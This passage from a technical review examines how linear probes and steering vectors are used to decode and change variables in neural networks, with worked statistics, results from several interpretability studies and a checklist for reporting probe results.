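Differences in variance remain, because the scatter within a class now comes from the inputs. Suppose that half of a set of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" are false, and that each activation is the sum of a vector for the city's actual country and a vector for the country named in the statement. If all countries are equally common in both positions, true and false statements have the same mean activation. A true statement adds the same vector twice, which gives four times the variance of a single vector, while a false statement adds two nearly unrelated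 vectors, which gives only twice the variance. True statements therefore have 1.41 times the standard deviation of false ones. With normally distributed activations, the best linear rule would be about 54% accurate, although the network has not computed whether the countries match.

Large samples also make tiny differences statistically significant. A mean difference of 0.02 standard deviations gives an accuracy of 50.4%, which is 2.5 standard errors above chance with 100,000 test inputs. Two large collections of text will almost always differ by that much in some direction, so the size of a difference matters more than whether there is one.

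Width and nonlinearity are a bigger problem in neural networks than in fMRI because, as shown earlier, they can make a variable linearly decodable even if the network never learned anything about it. But researchers can also run checks that brain imaging alone doesn't allow, such as probing an untrained copy of the network or changing its activations to see how the output changes.

### How much of a layer a variable occupies

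Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a probe can be accurate in two different kinds of network. In one, the probed variables account for most of what happens in the layer. In the other, which they call a kernel machine, the layer contains a great many nonlinear features of the input, and some weighted sum of them happens to equal the probed variable. They prove that enough random features will make any sufficiently smooth variable linearly decodable.

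They call the first kind a linear world model. Let z be the list of variables behind an input, such as the positions of the objects in a picture, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A network is a linear world model of z, with residual level σ², if its activations f(x) satisfy

f(x) = W·z(x) + μ + ε(x), with E|ε(x)|² ≤ σ²·‖W‖²,

where μ is a constant vector and the residual ε is uncorrelated with z. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the variance that the variables contribute to the layer. With σ² = 0.1, everything else in the layer contributes at most a tenth as much variance as the variables do.

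Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures to tell the two kinds of network apart. One of them, reverse predictivity, reverses the probe's regression by predicting the activations from the variables. The reverse R² is the share of the layer's total variance that this regression explains, and in a linear world model it is at least 1/(1 + σ²). Suppose a layer has 768 units, each with a variance of 1. Twelve of the units each equal a different one of 12 variables, and the other 756 are unrelated to those variables. An ordinary (forward) probe recovers all 12 variables perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 12/768, or about 0.016.

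The reverse R² has a maximum below 1 when r variables are too few to capture all the layer's variance, because they cannot explain more of it than the r largest principal components do. If the component variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1, two variables can explain at most 80% of the total, so a reverse R² of 0.4 would be half the maximum.

Spectral concentration measures how much the variables account for variation along the layer's leading directions. The researcher keeps the r largest components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and calculates the average share of their variance that a linear function of the variables explains. Transfer is the accuracy of a probe trained under one condition and tested under another, such as a different drawing style.

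Low scores rule out a linear world model, but high scores do not prove that there is one.

### Trained and untrained networks compared

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a linear probe recovers two variables almost perfectly from an untrained network. That network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They also trained 1,024-unit networks to output the two variables through a linear readout. The forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. The reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. A likely reason is that reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so the penalty favours high-variance directions.

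The other two measures were less reliable in wide networks. At 1,024 units, the untrained network had a spectral concentration of 0.71. A probe trained on its responses to the middle of the variables' range still had an R² of 0.89 outside that range.

The main test used DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without human labels. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in two styles. The variables were the 12 position coordinates, and the baseline was an untrained copy of DINOv3.

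| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when tested on the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly increased the share of the layer that the positions occupy, but DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer the strongest sign of learned structure because the gap between the trained and untrained networks persists across styles. That comparison is fair, but the probe's correlation is about 0.95 within a style (a forward R² of 0.91) and falls by half when the style changes.

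Using a fixed penalty on the probe's weights can make the untrained baseline too low. With a fixed penalty, the untrained network's forward R² was only 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised it to 0.66. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones, so the same penalty restricted a probe of them much more. The fixed penalty would have more than doubled the apparent benefit of training.

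Some baselines scored higher than the trained networks. For ResNet-50, an older image model, the forward R² was 0.95 without training and 0.93 with it. Linear regression on the raw pixels reached 0.995. Decoding an object's position from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to represent position. Training made more difference for small details. In drawings of single faces, the untrained version of DINOv3 matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, but its R² for the eyes and mouth was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 after training.

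On three standard benchmarks, which show a single object against a plain background, the untrained network usually had the higher reverse R². The first figure in each cell is for trained DINOv3 and the second for the untrained network:

| Benchmark | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
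| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In such simple pictures, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variance in the pixels, and an untrained network preserves much of that variance in its last layer. On dSprites, the untrained network's activations had only 1.9 effective dimensions. A network can therefore have a high reverse R² because it has changed its input very little.

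The comparison between the trained and untrained networks also depends on how the researcher codes the variables. On 3D Shapes, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's when each cyclic variable was coded as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 higher when every variable was coded as a single number. A reverse R² means little unless the researcher also reports the variables and their coding.

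### Small codes and curved codes

A layer can represent a variable linearly even if the variable accounts for little of the layer's variance. In the 768-unit example, each of the 12 variables shifts activity along its own direction in exact proportion to its value. The reverse R² is only 0.016 because the layer also contains many other things, as any general-purpose network's layers must. Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect pretrained networks to be linear world models. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, the forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger models may represent more things besides position. These results are good evidence that the probed variables do not account for most of the layer's variance, but not that any of them lacks a linear representation.

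The residual ε also mixes unrelated features with curvature in the code for the variable itself. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful but curved code gets a low score. For the circular code of motion directions described earlier, the reverse R² is 3/π² (about 0.30) if the researcher enters the angle as a single number and 1 if the researcher enters it as a sine and a cosine, although the activations are the same.

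To distinguish curvature from the effects of unrelated features, a researcher can average the activations for each value of the variable and measure how much of the variance between these averages a straight line explains. A line explains 75% for the half-circle of dim, medium and bright lights, whose averages are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). It explains 100% for a linear code, however much variance the layer's other features add. Sampling error inflates the variance between averages, so the researcher should calculate it by multiplying estimates from independent halves of the data.

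### Difference-in-means probes

Researchers often treat a probe's weights as the direction along which a network represents a variable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why logistic regression can give the wrong direction even when the representation is linear. If another feature varies along a direction that is not orthogonal to the variable's, weights tilted away from the variable's direction classify better because they cancel the interference from that feature.

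Suppose the means of true and false statements differ by (2, 0) across two units. Each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1, and another feature adds a variance of 4 along the direction (1, 1). The best weights are in the ratio 3 to −2, 34° away from the mean difference, and give 78.1% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for weights along the mean difference. The second unit gets a weight because it helps cancel the other feature's variance, and the voxel without signal in Hebart and Baker's second example received its weight for the same reason.

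Marks and Tegmark therefore also used the difference between the two class means as the direction. This difference directly estimates the quantity that the modest linear-representation claim is about. But the accuracy of such a probe does not test that claim, because the probe has the same weights as the nearest-centroid rule.

The experiments tested LLaMA-2 language models on simple true and false statements. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. A difference in variance could not plausibly explain such high accuracy on a new topic.

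Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and asked the model to label the statement. An effect of 0 means that the answer did not change. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as real true statements, or the reverse. For directions learned from statements about cities and their negations, the effects were:

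| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference in means | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The difference in means had the stronger effect in seven of eight conditions, although the probes classified about equally well. Part of this advantage may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. If the angle between the logistic weights and the mean difference is φ, the scaled logistic vector moves the activation only cos²φ of the way along the mean difference. That is 69% in the two-unit example and would be 16% with a cosine of 0.4. Comparing the two directions at equal lengths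 would show how much of the advantage comes from direction.

Even a direction that changes a model's output may not represent the variable the researcher has in mind. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction as the difference between mean activations for likely and unlikely endings of nonfactual text. Probes trained on that text were poor at classifying truth overall, but intervening along the direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the statements used for this test, so the intervention could not distinguish between them.

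### Decoding a variable and steering with it

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its output. Several 2026 studies compare which variables researchers can decode and which they can use for steering.

Steering along a probe's direction can work well. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Linear probes recovered the position of the robot's gripper with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, and its movement commands less accurately. To steer, the researchers add the smallest vector that brings the probe's reading into a target range. If the reading is s, the lower limit is t and the probe's weights are **w**, this vector is

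(t − s)·**w** / |**w**|².

If a linear probe has weights of (3, 4), a reading of 2 and a lower limit of 7, the smallest change to the activation vector that brings the reading up to the limit is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the reading by 5.

In tests of the model π0.5 on a real robot, the robot picked up a mug of coffee by its handle in 14% of trials without steering and 74% with it. Changing the written instruction raised the rate to only 46%. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender, it chose the banana in 52% of trials without steering and 100% with it.

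Steering failed for another variable in the same model, the amount of a task remaining. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports decoding this variable with an R² of 0.95. The paper calls this weak decodability, because it shows only that the probe works on new data of the same kind. Strong decodability requires the probe's output to change correctly when the relevant part of the input changes. Steerability requires a shift in the activations to affect the robot's actions in the same way as the corresponding change in the input.

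The progress probe failed the test of strong decodability because its reading hardly changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction. The failure may be due more to the robot's behaviour than to the probe. In a separate check on the fruit task, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 trials after the instruction changed, so an unchanged reading matched what the robot was doing.

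The probe also failed the steering test. Adding the progress direction at the first layer did not change the readings at later layers or bring the robot's actions closer to those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength, so this failure is much weaker evidence than the successes of Buurmeijer and colleagues, who varied the layer and the strength and found graded changes in the models' movement commands.

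*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removes the directions found by probes of robot actions and checks whether the actions change. This tests whether the output depends on those directions, while adding a vector tests only whether a direction can change the output.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tried many more ways of steering a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answered medical exam questions. Sometimes the model reasons at length and then gets a question wrong that it usually gets right, which Liu calls overthinking. A linear probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always answering "other error". The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the detailed results give a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

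The probe correctly classified 34% of the overthinking errors and 90% of the other errors, with an ROC area of 0.672. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures imply that the class means differ by about 0.74 standard deviations of the other errors' scores, and that the overthinking scores have a standard deviation about 1.3 times as large. The probe may therefore be using a difference in variance as well as in means.

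Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model with the overthinking signal, and none improved its answers to 1,273 questions, although the same code could steer the model's refusals. Equalising the class means with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with what the model needs to answer correctly. The mean difference for overthinking supports this, because it lies mostly along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. This explains why removing the direction lowers accuracy, but it leaves open whether the model has a separate representation of overthinking to steer.

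Liu's paper also contains an example of the error described earlier, removing class means estimated from all the data. Removing three mean-difference directions lowered the accuracy of a three-way probe from 51.4% to 25.8%, well below chance (33.3%). When Liu estimated the directions on separate data, removing them did not significantly change accuracy.

Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are the average activation for prompts that contain worked examples of a task minus the average for prompts without them. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make a model do the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six language models and tried to decode the answers by applying each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. Steering worked but decoding did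 not in 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, and the opposite happened in three. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering was 88% accurate, but the correct answer was among the decoder's top ten only 5.6% of the time.

The decoder was not a trained linear probe, so its failure does not show that such a probe would fail. The activations came from prompts without examples, so a function vector could supply the missing instruction and leave later layers to work out the answer. Nadaf then trained nonlinear probes, which recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The failures in the other 5 are weak evidence that the information was absent, because each task had at most 76 distinct training inputs. Nadaf's results show that a vector can steer a model towards an answer without pointing in the direction that represents it.

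### What an intervention shows about linearity

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to movement along a direction. This supports the readout claim, but it does not show that the class means differ. In the worked case, with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, suppose that a later unit becomes active whenever the response exceeds 1.36, which happens for 8.7% of A and 24.8% of B. If a researcher adds 0.68 to every response from A, the unit becomes active for 24.8% of A as well. The intervention gives A the same activation rate as B, even though the original classes differed only in variance.

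Successful steering also does not show that a network represents a variable along a straight line. If the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday turns Monday into Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday moves it about 18° back towards Wednesday instead of forward to Friday, so a researcher who tested only Monday would miss the curve.

Steering gives better evidence for a linear code if adding the same vector changes the variable by the same amount from every starting value, and doubling the vector doubles the change. A gradual response to stronger steering is not conclusive, because any smooth function is almost linear over a small enough range. Output probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the researcher should measure the change before the output reaches its limits.

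Failed steering does not show that the representation is nonlinear, because the direction, layer or strength may have been wrong, or the network may decode the variable elsewhere.

### The argument from a transformer's architecture

Saurez and colleagues argue that the transformer architecture explains why linear probes work. Transformers pass on information through linear maps, including the output layer and the part of each attention head that copies information from one token to another. According to their theorem, any feature that such a map decodes must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

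The proof assumes that there are weights **w** for which

**w**·**h**(c) = g(f(c))

in every context c, where **h**(c) is the activation, f(c) is the feature's value and g assigns a number to each value. Two contexts with the same value then have the same weighted sum. Their activations can differ only at right angles to **w**, so the relevant information lies along a fixed direction.

The theorem assumes that a feature is linearly decodable without error in every context, which is what it is supposed to explain. It also does not apply to a probe that is right 60% or even 90% of the time.

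If a network with a linear output layer answers 95% of questions correctly, that output layer is itself a linear classifier with 95% accuracy on the last hidden layer's activations. The modular-division networks described earlier had a nonlinear output stage, and linear probes of their activations often failed. This suggests that the output stage can affect the layer that feeds it, but it doesn't show that earlier layers must be linear too. Lee and colleagues make the same objection to earlier mathematical work on linear representations, whose guarantees cover only the last hidden layer.

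In earlier layers, the components that receive the activations are often nonlinear. A pair of ReLU units can detect a difference in variance, as shown earlier. Attention heads multiply activations together to determine which tokens to copy from. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that work this way.

The theory does make a testable prediction. Saurez and colleagues argue that the activation for a word such as "France" gives the direction for France in any text. They used these directions to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without training on any descriptions. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head was 83% accurate for five countries, 84% for six kinds of animal and 52% for six emotions. This is good evidence that names and descriptions share directions, but the emotion result is far from the perfect decoding that the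 theorem assumes.

The results are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, the best head classified only 25% of the animals correctly. With 144 heads and 300 descriptions, the best head would reach about 22% even if every head were guessing independently.

### A checklist for reporting a probe result

The order matters, because a problem at one step can change the meaning of every later result.

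1. **Claim.** State whether the result is meant to show information, readout or a linear representation. Name the model, the layer, the dataset, and the variable and its coding. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is not well defined without these details. For example, they cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs such as a company and its chief executive.
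2. **Data split.** Keep inputs with the same template, topic or source question together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. Use separate data to choose the layer, the attention head and the penalty.
3. **Accuracy.** Report the accuracy for each class, the balanced accuracy and the ROC area calculated from scores, all with confidence intervals. If one class is mostly right and the other mostly wrong, suspect a difference in variance or a badly placed threshold.
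4. **Baselines.** Train the same kind of probe on the raw input, on an untrained copy of the network and, if the probe averages over tokens, on random vectors with the same text lengths. Choose the penalty separately for each.
5. **Means and variances.** Estimate the cross-validated distance between the class means, and report how widely each class scatters along the probe's direction. If the means are too close to explain the accuracy, try a quadratic classifier.
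6. **Shape.** To claim that activity changes in proportion to a variable, test at least three values, and preferably many more. Report how much of the variance between their average activations a straight line explains.
7. **Transfer.** Without retraining, test the probe on new topics, wordings or styles, and on new combinations of the variable with other features. Check that its reading changes when the variable changes and everything else stays the same.
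8. **Share of the layer.** To claim that a variable is a main axis of the representation, report the reverse R² and its ceiling, and give the same figures for the raw input and the untrained network.
9. **Use.** To claim that the network uses the variable, change the activations. Compare the difference in means, the probe's weights and random directions at equal lengths, over several layers and strengths. Start from different values of the variable, and report any effects on unrelated behaviour.
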